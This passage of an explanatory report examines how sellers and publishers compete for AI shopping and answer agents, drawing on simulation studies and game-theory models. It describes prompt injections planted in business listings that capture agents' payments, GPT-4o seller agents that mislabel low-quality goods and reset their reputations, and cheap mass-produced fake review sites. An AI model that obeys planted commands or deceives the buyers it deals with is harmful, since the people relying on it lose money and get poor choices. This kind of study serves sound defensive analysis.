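The gains also came with lower scores for accuracy. A language model graded the answers 8.29 for faithfulness when no page had been rewritten and 4.90 with the new method. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that this score measures departure from the original text, so adding a true fact to a page can lower it. Their instructions also prohibited invented sources and figures. But the scores don't show how much of the new material was true, and a camera maker under pressure to stand out has a reason not to check it.

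### Whether publishers ever stop revising

If each change by one maker gives the other a reason to respond, the revisions may never end. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) study this with a simplified mathematical model in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. Each document is a point in space, and the AI's answer is a weighted average of the documents it uses and what it already knows. A publisher earns credit for being close to the answer and is penalized for moving away from what it originally wanted to say. Publishers take turns making any change that improves their own result.

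Whether publishers stop revising their documents depends on how the system divides credit. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the document closest to the answer gets all the credit. There may then be no stable outcome, because a tiny revision can win or lose everything. For example, publisher A moves its text slightly closer to the answer than publisher B's, B overtakes A, and this continues until one of them decides the next revision isn't worth making and returns to its original text. The other can then move back toward its own original, and the cycle starts again. In simulations with five publishers, revisions under this rule almost never stopped.

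Dekel and colleagues prove that revisions must stop if credit declines linearly with distance and the system uses every document. Whenever a publisher gains from a revision, one overall quantity rises by exactly the same amount, so the publishers can't keep repeating the same cycle of revisions. Economists call this a potential game. The proof fails if the system uses only the closest few documents, because a small revision can then push another document out of the answer. A third rule, which shares credit smoothly but not linearly, has no such guarantee, although revisions stopped in every simulation in which the system used all five documents.

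An agent that reads ten pages from the whole web and recommends one camera has both of the features that cause instability. Instability isn't necessarily bad for the buyer. In most simulations, the winner-takes-all rule gave users more relevant answers and citations than the two more stable rules, while publishers did worse because repeated revisions reduced their gains. However, when the answer depended only on the publishers' documents, it was less relevant under winner-takes-all. Publishers in the model can also compete only by changing what their pages are about. They can't make false claims or plant commands, so the model omits most of what makes the camera buyer's position risky.

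### Paying for facts instead of punishing tricks

A search company can also change what sellers compete on. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, first simulated what happens when the company only warns its model about manipulative pages. Over five rounds, a seller used an automated tool to rewrite its product pages. The pages filled with unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers became worse than they were without any rewriting.

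Their alternative gives sellers credit for facts. The system compares each page with its previous version and counts factual details that appear in both but are easier to find in the new one. On a page about earphones, the battery life and weight would count if the old version already gave them, but "industry-leading" would not. The system subtracts this credit, up to a limit, from a score for suspicious rewriting, then moves pages with lower scores up in the model's input without removing any.

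The table compares this system with three ordinary defences on product searches using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first column of figures shows the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that each defence removed. The second compares the pages' final visibility with their visibility before any rewriting.

| Defence | Visibility taken away | Final change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the model | 2.7% | −2.0% |
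| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% |
| Deleting typical optimization phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| Credit for facts | 14.4% | +2.2% |

Xu and colleagues add the two figures to get a net score. Their system scored highest in all nine combinations of three datasets and three models, one of them Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the best alternative by 12.1 points on average.

This score is less informative than it looks. Write *g*₀ for a page's original visibility, *g*ₐ for its visibility after rewriting and *g*_d for its visibility once the defence acts. The score is

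(*g*ₐ − *g*_d)/*g*ₐ + (*g*_d − *g*₀)/*g*₀ = *g*_d (1/*g*₀ − 1/*g*ₐ).

The score can be high only if rewriting had raised the page's visibility before the defence acted. The figures in the table imply that visibility had risen by about 19% under the credit system and about 1% with the warning. The system therefore scored well largely because it had encouraged more effective rewriting. That is good if the rewriting made real facts easier to find, but the score doesn't measure this.

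Direct ratings of quality give the credit system some support, though the improvements are small. Language models rated the rewritten pages at 0.760 with the credit system, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 for the other defences. They rated the answers at 0.520, compared with 0.506 to 0.515. The system needed all its parts. Without the penalty for suspicious rewriting, sellers collected the credit and the net score turned negative. Telling the model which facts had passed the check, without changing the order of the pages, achieved no more than the plain warning, which fits the evidence from *C-SEO Bench* that position matters more than wording.

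The simulated seller could exploit the rule somewhat when the researchers told it how the system worked. The net score fell but stayed well above that of the warning. Checking facts against other web pages was easier to exploit, because the seller could publish a page to support its own false claims, and many of these then went undetected. The system therefore relies on the page's previous version, and new pages, which have no previous version, earn no credit.

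The previous version of the page may itself be false, though. If maker A's page has contained an invented laboratory result from the start, moving that result to the top would count as making a supported fact easier to find. The system discourages sellers from adding new falsehoods, but it can't detect those already there.

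## Sellers competing for a purchasing agent

Suppose the user now tells the agent to buy a camera instead of asking which one is best. The agent searches a marketplace, reads listings and reviews, asks sellers questions, receives offers and pays. The sellers face the same prisoner's dilemma as rival web publishers, but they can also respond to the agent by answering its questions, adjusting the price or hurrying to make the first offer.

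### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which language models both buy and sell. Each buyer agent represents a customer who wants one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. In a second version, the customers hire contractors. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

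A search shows the buyer agent only the names and descriptions of businesses, so the buyer agent has to ask seller agents about prices and amenities. Seller agents reply and send offers that list items and prices. The buyer agent can then accept an offer by paying.

A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes every item and amenity. The customer's utility is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, and *V* is the value of a satisfied request, set at twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, *V* is $40. A matching meal for $18 gives a utility of $22, but the same meal without the required outdoor seating gives −$18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

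With an ordinary search, the commercial models did better than choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes, or choosing the cheapest of those restaurants without checking amenities. When the researchers gave each buyer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Asking sellers questions was therefore useful once the search had found suitable ones.

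When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its outcomes still got worse. A large number of unsuitable sellers can therefore harm the customer even if none of them lies.

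### One manipulator or several

Bansal and colleagues compared five kinds of manipulative business description with an honest one. Three used familiar sales tactics: false credentials such as a Michelin Guide listing, invented popularity, and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections, a basic instruction to choose the restaurant and a stronger version disguised as an emergency alert with invented scandals about its competitors.

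| Buyer's model | Sales tactics | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear effect, especially from credentials and popularity | Often captured every payment |

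A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to pay anyone, so its results provide little evidence about manipulation. All these models are from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the best current models.

The table probably describes one manipulator among honest sellers. The paper doesn't give the number of manipulators, but Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes payments going to "the manipulative agent", in the singular. The stronger injection also contained accusations against all the other restaurants, which makes most sense if only one restaurant used it.

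Bansal and colleagues report no test in which several competing sellers manipulated the buyer at once. In terms of the repeated game between two sellers, they measured the temptation to attack while rivals refrain (*T*) but not what happens when everyone attacks (*Q*). A lone seller could take every payment from a GPT-4o buyer, but three sellers using the same injection couldn't each take every payment.

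### The advantage of answering first

The researchers also tested whether the order of listings affected the choice among three identical businesses. The strongest models chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the last business in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Depending on the model and market, buyer agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of purchases. In one set of results, GPT-4o always accepted it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, but it still accepted 60% of first offers and only 13.3% of third offers in the contractor market.

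Almost all these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each figure probably comes from about 15 purchases. That is enough to establish a preference as strong as 14 out of 15, but Qwen3-4B's preference for the last restaurant on the list could be chance.

It is less clear how much the habit harms customers. Accepting the first offer did no harm if the offers were identical, as the businesses in the listing test were. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early acceptance helps explain why longer search results reduced welfare, since an agent that contacts many unsuitable sellers is more likely to get a poor offer first. But the agents also had more text to read and often contacted the wrong businesses, so the fall in welfare can't be attributed to early acceptance alone.

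If agents behave this way, an agent that searches ten listings may consider only one offer. Maker A could then gain more by answering in half a second than by improving its camera. Bansal and colleagues warn about this race for speed. A marketplace could prevent it by holding offers until a deadline and delivering them together.

Shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues also found systematic biases in what agents buy, according to *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026).

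### What the buyer's questions give away

Alavi and Nozari studied whether a seller can work out how much a customer would pay. In their experiment, a buyer agent talked to a seller agent about wireless headphones for up to four turns. Some buyer agents had no budget but had a description of the customer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. Others had a budget in dollars and were told to keep it secret. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

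The researchers ran 60 conversations with each type of instruction at each of six price levels from $50 to $500. When the buyer agent had a description, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the customer was meant to be willing to pay, and the average error was $48. When it had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only $0.21 for every extra dollar, and the average error was $92.

Deleting every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped, since the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. The buyer agent's questions revealed what kind of customer it represented. An agent acting for a frequent flyer asks about noise cancellation and comfort, and seems less concerned about a $40 difference in price.

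The researchers invented the customers, though, and wrote each description to suggest a certain price level. The experiment therefore tests whether one model can infer the price level that another model is acting out, and real people fit such types less neatly.

Competition should limit the damage. Maker A gains little from learning that the user would pay $500 if maker B offers a similar camera for $400 and the agent compares them. But if the agent accepts the first reasonable offer, A can charge closer to $500.

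### What sellers said they would do and what they did

A marketplace can also show buyers how a seller has treated earlier customers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested whether seller agents would exploit such a reputation system. Each market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. The researchers ran five markets under each set of conditions. Buyers saw a product's advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learned the product's true quality only after paying. Prices were fixed.

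| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

The sellers cheated without being told to, but their instructions made profit the only objective, allowed them to advertise any quality and showed the profit from a false claim. The instructions also offered an action that let a seller return to the market with a fresh reputation.

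In every round, the researchers interviewed each seller separately and kept the answers out of its memory. They asked it to imagine that this was the last round and that its reputation would then be deleted, and every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods. They also asked it to imagine that past fraud had earned it many bad reviews, and in 63.4% of answers the seller chose to return under a new identity. The sellers were choosing between two options in an imagined situation, so their answers are weak evidence of a plan. The first question also didn't cover whether the seller would lie about the low-quality goods.

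The sellers' actions were less extreme. They reset their reputations in 10.6 of their 100 decisions per run. Of the units they listed, 26.2% were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. Lei and colleagues don't explain why the figure was lower, at 13% (45.8 of 357 units), in a separate comparison under the same rules.

The last round is a direct check on the unanimous answer about the end of the market. In that comparison, the average number of genuine high-quality units was at least 13 in every round. Each seller could afford to make at most four, so on average more than three of the ten sellers must still have been making them in the last round, even though all ten had been told how many rounds there were.

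Sellers also had little reason to be honest. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, and they did, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. A seller who spent its whole budget on cheating could earn $54 per round, compared with $16 from selling high-quality goods honestly. Lei and colleagues calculate that sellers interested only in profit would have cheated in every round. GPT-4o cheated much less than that. Because the sellers never had to compete for customers, the study can't show whether ratings would restrain sellers who do.

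Human sellers also behave worse as they prepare to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

### Honesty in human and AI markets

Ratings are even less useful when buyers can't judge quality after the purchase. The owner of a broken camera, for example, may not know whether it needs a cheap cleaning or an expensive new part. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 and compared them with an experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

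In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers. A buyer had a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A small repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems. A large repair cost 6 and fixed either kind. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

The table shows how often sellers chose the small repair for a large problem over 16 rounds. The researchers gave some AI sellers no goal, told others to maximise their own payoff and told others to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer.

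| What buyers can observe | People | AI, no stated goal | AI, own payoff | AI, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the problem was solved | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Also which seller it was | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Also which repair the seller did | 53% | 100% | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| Both | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

Human sellers cheated less when human buyers had more information. How much the AI sellers cheated depended far more on one sentence about their goal than on any of these rules. This is a problem for a marketplace, which usually can't see the instructions a seller has given its agent.

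The AI buyers also did little to discipline sellers, because they paid attention mainly to prices. Suppose the buyer can see which repair the seller did. If the small repair is priced at 3 and the large one at 7, the seller earns a profit of 1 on either, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. If the small repair is priced at 4 instead, it earns 2 while the large one still earns 1, so a profit-seeking seller will always do the small repair. The buyer then pays 4 for a 50% chance of gaining 10, an expected payoff of 1, which is less than the 1.6 from staying out.

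In single-round markets, AI sellers with no stated goal charged an average of 4 and 7, and every buyer came. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9. Those prices left equal profits, and honest repairs would have given buyers 3 on average, but no buyer came.

When the markets ran for 16 rounds, sellers competed by cutting prices. An active AI seller served between 2.5 and 4 of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.6 in the human markets. A seller could therefore attract most of the customers with a low price even if it cheated them. An honest repairer with higher prices would struggle to survive.

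### Deposits, liability and ranking

A marketplace can make cheating less profitable by requiring sellers to back their claims with money. Lei and colleagues tested this by letting a seller place an $8 deposit behind a claim of high quality. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit. If a buyer challenges with probability *p*, cheating earns the seller 6 − 8*p*, while selling high-quality goods honestly earns 4, so honesty is more profitable when *p* is more than one-quarter.

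The deposit multiplied by the chance of a successful claim must exceed what the seller saves by cheating. If a dealer saves $100 by shipping a refurbished camera as new, and only one buyer in ten notices and wins a claim, the deposit has to exceed $1,000.

With optional deposits, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

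Lost deposits don't appear to have caused the improvement. The sellers made 364.6 honest high-quality sales at a profit of $4 each, 83 honest low-quality sales at $1 and 14 deceptive sales at $6. These add up to $1,625.40, which is the reported total, so no lost deposits were deducted. The sellers who cheated may not have offered deposits, the buyers may not have challenged them, or the reported total may have left out the penalties. Since buyers bought everything, a seller could have cheated without a deposit and still made the full $6. The model may have been responding more to the description of the rules than to the money at stake.

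In further runs, the sellers could message one another and saw warnings about higher fees, a price war or debts. Even without deposits, there were fewer than ten deceptive sales per run. Deposits almost eliminated deceptive sales when the warnings were about fees or debts, but made little difference when they were about a price war.

Liability was more dependable in the repair markets. When the rules required sellers to solve the customer's problem, every buyer took part, even in single-round markets. Without liability, buyers usually stayed out of single-round markets unless prices were very low. Sellers with selfish goals or no goals still charged for large repairs after doing small ones, so buyers overpaid, but their cameras were fixed. However, the simulation enforced liability perfectly. A real marketplace has to find the seller and decide who is right, which is hard if a fake shop has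 already disappeared.

Checking claims before publication works best when the claims are specific. A marketplace can check a restaurant's claim to be listed in the Michelin Guide against the guide, but it can't easily check a claim to have the best tacos in town.

Ranking affects every seller, and Bansal and colleagues' results with three good matches suggest that it is the operator's strongest tool. A short, accurate list helps customers, but it also gives great power to whoever chooses the three matches.

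### The operator as another interested party

None of these studies gave the marketplace a profit motive. A real operator may charge sellers a commission or sell them higher positions in the listings. At a commission of 10%, it earns $50 from a $500 camera and $40 from a $400 one, so it has a reason to rank the more expensive camera first even if the cheaper one suits the user better. Doing so is profitable only if the user is unlikely to notice and shop elsewhere, since losing a customer could cost the operator more than $10 in future commissions.

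An operator can influence the choice without writing anything false, by deciding which ten listings the agent sees and in what order. If all ten were honest, *h* would equal *k* in the notation used for the camera search and there would be no attackers, but the answer could still serve the operator. Comparing the listings with one another wouldn't reveal a better camera that the operator left out.

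The operator may also see every conversation between buyers and sellers. Alavi and Nozari propose several ways to keep sellers from learning what a customer would pay, including an intermediary that hides who the customer is. If the operator is that intermediary, the information goes to the operator, which also earns more when the price is higher.

Disputes create a similar conflict. An operator that depends on sellers' fees may be slow to rule against a large seller, especially if the operator has to pay refunds itself. Making the operator liable for fraud it could have prevented would give it a stronger reason to check sellers, though it might then admit only well-known ones.

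Bansal and colleagues favour open markets in which any agent can find and contact any other. A buyer agent could then compare offers from several marketplaces, which would make biased ranking easier to detect and less profitable. But an open market also lets in the fake shop, and its messages can reach more agents. Microsoft later reported that even GPT-5 struggled in larger networks of agents, where a single malicious message could spread from agent to agent.

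## When competing interested sources reveal the truth

Competition between sellers has mostly hurt the user in the cases so far, but courts rely on similar competition to bring out the truth, since each side has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works. They assumed that interested parties can withhold facts but can't lie, because the reader can verify whatever they state.

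### Facts that the reader can verify

Suppose maker A's camera takes 200, 300, 400 or 500 photos per battery charge, and the buyer considers each figure equally likely. Maker A knows the true figure and can either publish it or withhold it.

A sophisticated buyer can work out A's figure without a second seller. If A publishes nothing, the buyer reasons that a maker with a 500-photo battery would have said so. The remaining possible figures average 300, so a maker with a 400-photo battery would also have published rather than be taken for average. The same reasoning then rules out 300, and the buyer concludes that the figure is 200. This works only if the buyer knows that battery life matters, that A has the figure and that A wants to look good.

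A less sophisticated buyer who sees no figure might assume the average of the four possible figures, 350. Maker A would then hide a figure of 200 or 300. But if maker B has tested A's camera and can publish the same verifiable figure, B will publish it if it is 200 or 300, and A will publish it if it is 400 or 500. The buyer learns the truth every time without thinking about anyone's motives, because any mistake about A's camera hurts one of the two makers, and that maker can correct it.

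Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the reader's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. Competition alone is not generally enough. If the batteries in A's and B's cameras swell in hot weather and maker C's don't, neither A nor B gains by mentioning it. A buyer could still grow suspicious because no page covers hot weather, but only if they already knew that batteries can swell.

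Disclosure costs also have to be low. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, extra sources can leave the reader worse off. A seller who stays silent risks having the reader assume the worst. If other sources will probably correct that assumption, silence is less risky and the seller has less reason to disclose. When hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, the effect can reverse, and each source reveals more if the others do.

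A simpler calculation illustrates the danger of leaving the work to others. Suppose exposing A's false laboratory result costs 4 and is worth 10 to every rival, whoever does it. A single rival will always expose it. If there are *n* rivals who can't agree on who should pay, each is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent is 0.4. The chance that nobody exposes the result is then

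0.4^(*n*/(*n* − 1)),

which is 16% with two rivals, 32% with five and 36% with ten.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that don't directly affect the speaker's payoff and that the reader can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a single biased expert will not reveal everything they know through cheap talk.

Suppose the right amount for the user to spend on a camera is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A dealer knows the right amount but would like the user to spend $100 more. If the user trusted the dealer's exact figure, the dealer would inflate it. The most informative report that the dealer has no reason to falsify is whether the right amount is below or above $300. The user then spends $150 or $650, the midpoints of the two ranges. The cutoff is $300 because, when that is the right amount, the dealer wants the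 user to spend $400, which is equally far from $150 and $650.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert, who speaks after hearing the first. Both experts know the truth, but no equilibrium (a situation in which no one can gain by changing strategy alone) always reveals it in full. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. The first dealer can slightly overstate the right amount, and the second, who also wants the user to spend more, has no reason to object. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with rebuttals may reveal the whole truth.

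When two dealers with the same bias report simultaneously, the user can follow the lower figure. If one dealer tells the truth, the other can't raise the user's spending by exaggerating, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) points out that this fails if the dealers agree beforehand to exaggerate, or if experts make even rare mistakes. Website owners can also read one another's pages before writing their own, which makes their situation closer to the case where experts speak in turn.

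### Asking each adviser about the other's business

Biased experts can be much more useful when a decision involves more than one quantity, as most do. Battaglini (2002) proves that two experts can almost always reveal the full truth about those quantities, however large their biases.

Suppose the user needs a camera body and a lens. One dealer sells bodies and wants the user to spend $300 too much on the body, but has no stake in the lens. Another sells lenses and wants the user to overspend on the lens, but has no stake in the body. The user asks each dealer only about the item the other sells.

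The model assumes that each dealer wants the two amounts to be as close as possible to the dealer's own preferred pair. If the lens dealer is truthful and the body dealer misstates the lens price by *t* dollars, the outcome is

√(300² + *t*²)

from the body dealer's preferred pair. This distance is smallest when *t* = 0, so the body dealer tells the truth. The same would hold if the bias were $3,000.

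The biases don't have to match separate products. On a graph with body spending on one axis and lens spending on the other, each dealer's bias is an arrow. The user asks each dealer for the true position along a line perpendicular to that dealer's arrow, because the dealer gains nothing from a small lie in that direction. The two answers together locate the point unless the arrows point in the same or opposite directions, as they do when two makers disagree only about whether the user should buy A's camera or B's.

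The arrangement works despite occasional mistakes because the two reports address different questions and don't need to match. In this version of the model, it also works despite secret agreements between the dealers, since they can't find a joint lie that both would stick to. But the user has to know the direction of each dealer's bias, so an agent that doesn't know who owns a page can't tell which of the page's claims to believe.

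*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that limits on the user's choices cause a further difficulty. Suppose the user has $1,000. The body dealer reports that the lens should cost $700, and the lens dealer reports that the body should cost $600. At least one report is wrong, and the user can't act on both. The user could discourage such lies by threatening to buy nothing, which neither dealer wants, but the threat would be hard to believe if the two figures exceeded the budget by only $1.

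If the user has to spend the full $1,000 on the body and lens together, even that threat is unavailable, because any money taken from one dealer goes to the other. In general, when biases are large, full revelation requires some possible choice that is bad for both advisers. Ambrus and Takahashi also consider users who react only slightly to slight disagreements. With such users, full revelation fails in many two-dimensional problems, however small the biases are, but advisers can still convey something useful if their biases aren't exactly opposite.

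### Tests that sellers commission

Sellers can also influence buyers by choosing which tests to run. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) models senders who at first know no more than the reader. Each sender chooses a test in advance, and the reader sees the result whatever it is.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that A's camera is better for the user than B's, and the user will buy A's if this chance is at least 50%. If only A can commission a test, it will choose one that its camera always passes when it is better and passes three times in seven when it is worse. The camera then passes 60% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that it is the better one to 50%, so the user buys it after every pass. Half of those purchases are mistakes.

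If B can also commission tests of A's camera, the user learns the truth, because one maker always wants to remove any remaining doubt. Suppose A's test leaves the user 60% sure that A's camera is better, which is enough to guarantee a sale. B would gain by adding a conclusive test, which would cut A's chance of a sale to 60%. If the user were only 40% sure and about to buy B's camera, A would gain by adding the conclusive test.

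Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition between senders can increase or decrease how much they reveal. Competing senders are certain to reveal no less than they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants, if and only if each sender can add enough to what the others have revealed to produce any more informative result the senders could have produced together. Under this condition, if collusion would reveal more, at least one sender would prefer the collusive result and could bring it about alone.

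The ten slots break this condition because adding one piece of evidence can remove another. B's new test, for example, can push an honest reviewer's page out of the agent's input. Makers who see their results before deciding whether to publish also fall outside the model. Still, competition can help even if each seller can test only its own product. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study similar sellers competing for one customer and find that each seller reveals more as the number of sellers grows, approaching full disclosure.

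### When the user's interests lie within the mix

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies this line of research to AI models that advise a user. Each model's developer has its own interests and fixes how the model will converse. The user knows how each model behaves, talks to all of them and then acts. Developers care whether the user listens to their models only because that can influence the user's action.

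Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the value to the user of action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for its value to adviser *i*. All values lie between 0 and 1. The condition is that some weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and some constant *s* satisfy

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₘ*U*ₘ(*a*, *y*) + *s* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and state, where *m* is the number of advisers and ε is a small error.

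Suppose makers A and B each have an adviser. Both makers care mostly about sales but slightly about satisfying the buyer, perhaps because returns are expensive. In the table, the buyer's satisfaction has one-tenth of the weight.

| Outcome | User | Maker A | Maker B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A's, and A's is better | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Buys A's, but B's is better | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
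| Buys B's, but A's is better | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Buys B's, and B's is better | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Each column of four numbers is a point in four-dimensional space. The possible mixes of two advisers form the line segment between their points. Three advisers usually give a triangle, and more give a solid shape, the convex hull. The user's point must lie in or near this shape, after a shift by the constant *s*, but it doesn't have to be close to any single adviser's point.

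Here the average is 0.45 plus one-tenth of the user's value. Subtracting 0.45 and multiplying by ten therefore gives the user's column, and the main theorem allows both steps. The makers' conflicting interests in the sale cancel out, leaving only their shared concern for the user. Collina and colleagues give the similar example of a doctor advised by several models, each favouring a different drug company's products.

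The proof starts from the fact that any adviser could switch to behaving as a perfectly aligned one would, which would give the user the best achievable result. In equilibrium, each adviser does at least as well as it would after switching. The same is then true of the weighted mix of their interests. Because that mix is within ε of the user's own interests, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. In the table, if each camera is better half the time, full honesty gives each maker 0.55 on average. If the user does worse than under full honesty, the makers' total falls below 1.1, so at least one of them would gain by telling the truth.

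This version assumes that the switch has the same effect whichever adviser makes it, which holds if one candid adviser could teach the user the best action. The assumption is unnecessary if the user tests all the advisers and then relies only on the best one. Another version covers users who choose somewhat randomly, and they only have to learn roughly how good each action is. However, its guarantee can require extremely long conversations. With two actions, the formula gives 60 trillion rounds to keep the user's estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 90% probability. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds.

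The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the makers cared only about sales, no mix of their interests would depend on which camera was better. The smallest possible ε would be 0.5, and the guarantee would be worthless. Yet in the example with commissioned tests, two such makers revealed everything.

### How well real preferences fit the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of advisers can match a user better than any single adviser does. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 reworded prompts to represent the advisers. The best mix had 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For film ratings, where the user was the average of real viewers, the reduction was 71%. Weighting the advisers equally worked poorly, and for films it was worse than using the best single adviser. In opinion surveys, a weighted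 combination of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

These results show that suitable mixes can exist, but the advisers had no stake in the decision. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every relevant action and state. A mix with half the average error could still have a large maximum error, which would make the guarantee weak.

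Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games in which the user picks the best of up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theory predicts, and adding a second adviser usually improved the user's result significantly. The games involved no language models, so they don't show whether real systems would reach such equilibria. The researchers acknowledge that their theory assumes a user who draws correct conclusions from everything the advisers say, and advisers who commit to fixed behaviour. They expect cheap-talk models to become more relevant as AI agents adapt over time.

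### Why pages on the web may not behave like advisers

In all these models, a source can change only what the reader believes, and the reader then chooses. A prompt injection can bypass that choice. In the table, if the agent obeys A's command to buy its camera, A gets 0.95 on average, compared with 0.55 when the user learns the truth. If the agent ignores a failed command and B is truthful, A still gets 0.55, so A loses nothing by trying. If the agent instead bought B's camera whenever it detected a command from A, A would gain from attacking only if more than 56% of its attacks succeeded. But B could exploit this rule by planting a command in A's name.

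Rivals also share some interests. Both makers want a sale, so neither has much reason to say that the user's old camera is good enough. If keeping it is worth 1 to the user and buying either camera is worth 0, each maker gets 0.1 when the user keeps it, while a sale gives the makers 0.45 on average. No weighting of the makers' payoffs makes keeping the old camera the best outcome. The agent needs a source that doesn't profit from a sale, but such sources often have the least reason to compete for a slot.

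Many facts that the agent could verify in principle are impractical to check. Maker A can invent a laboratory result in minutes, but maker B needs a laboratory to refute it. Even then, the agent may see two conflicting reports and be unable to tell which is genuine, which reduces the dispute to cheap talk. Competition is more useful for claims that the agent can check itself, such as a price or a warranty period.

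Unequal resources can keep a correction from reaching the agent. B can expose A's omission only if B's page gets a slot, and in the poisoning contests described earlier, the strongest method left one rival with almost no slots. A small repair shop that knows about the swelling batteries may never appear in the agent's search results.

The agent also often can't tell how many parties are behind its sources. If A secretly owns two review sites, following the lower of their figures doesn't protect the user, because A can raise both. The second site also doesn't add a different interest, since it serves A's preferred outcome too.

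## One party posing as many, and parties that coordinate

Suppose maker A wants more than two of the agent's ten slots. It sets up three more review sites, each with its own name, design and invented editor. If all three rank well, the agent sees five sources in favour of A's camera and no sign that one company wrote them all. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term that *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced for computer networks. Such networks often guard against dishonest members by giving several members the same job and comparing the results. The comparison doesn't help if one member is doing the job under several names.

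Douceur distinguishes parties from the identities they present. A computer that knows the others only through their messages can observe the identities but not the parties behind them. Douceur proves that, without a trusted authority to match identities to parties, Sybil attacks, in which one party presents many identities, are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. The proof assumes a favorable network, where every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. An agent reading the open web is usually in a worse position, since anyone can publish a page under any name.

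False identities also reduce a system's margin of safety. If each bad party can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a certain share of bad identities tolerates only 1/*g* of that share of bad parties. An agent that can cope with five bad pages can cope with five dishonest companies with one page each, but only one dishonest company with five pages.

Until recently, a company that wanted five convincing reviews in different styles had to pay people to write them. For the benchmark described below, a small language model wrote almost 18,000 planted passages in about 48 hours of GPU time, under ten seconds each. The main remaining costs are registering domains and getting pages to rank.

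### How much agreement between outlets counts

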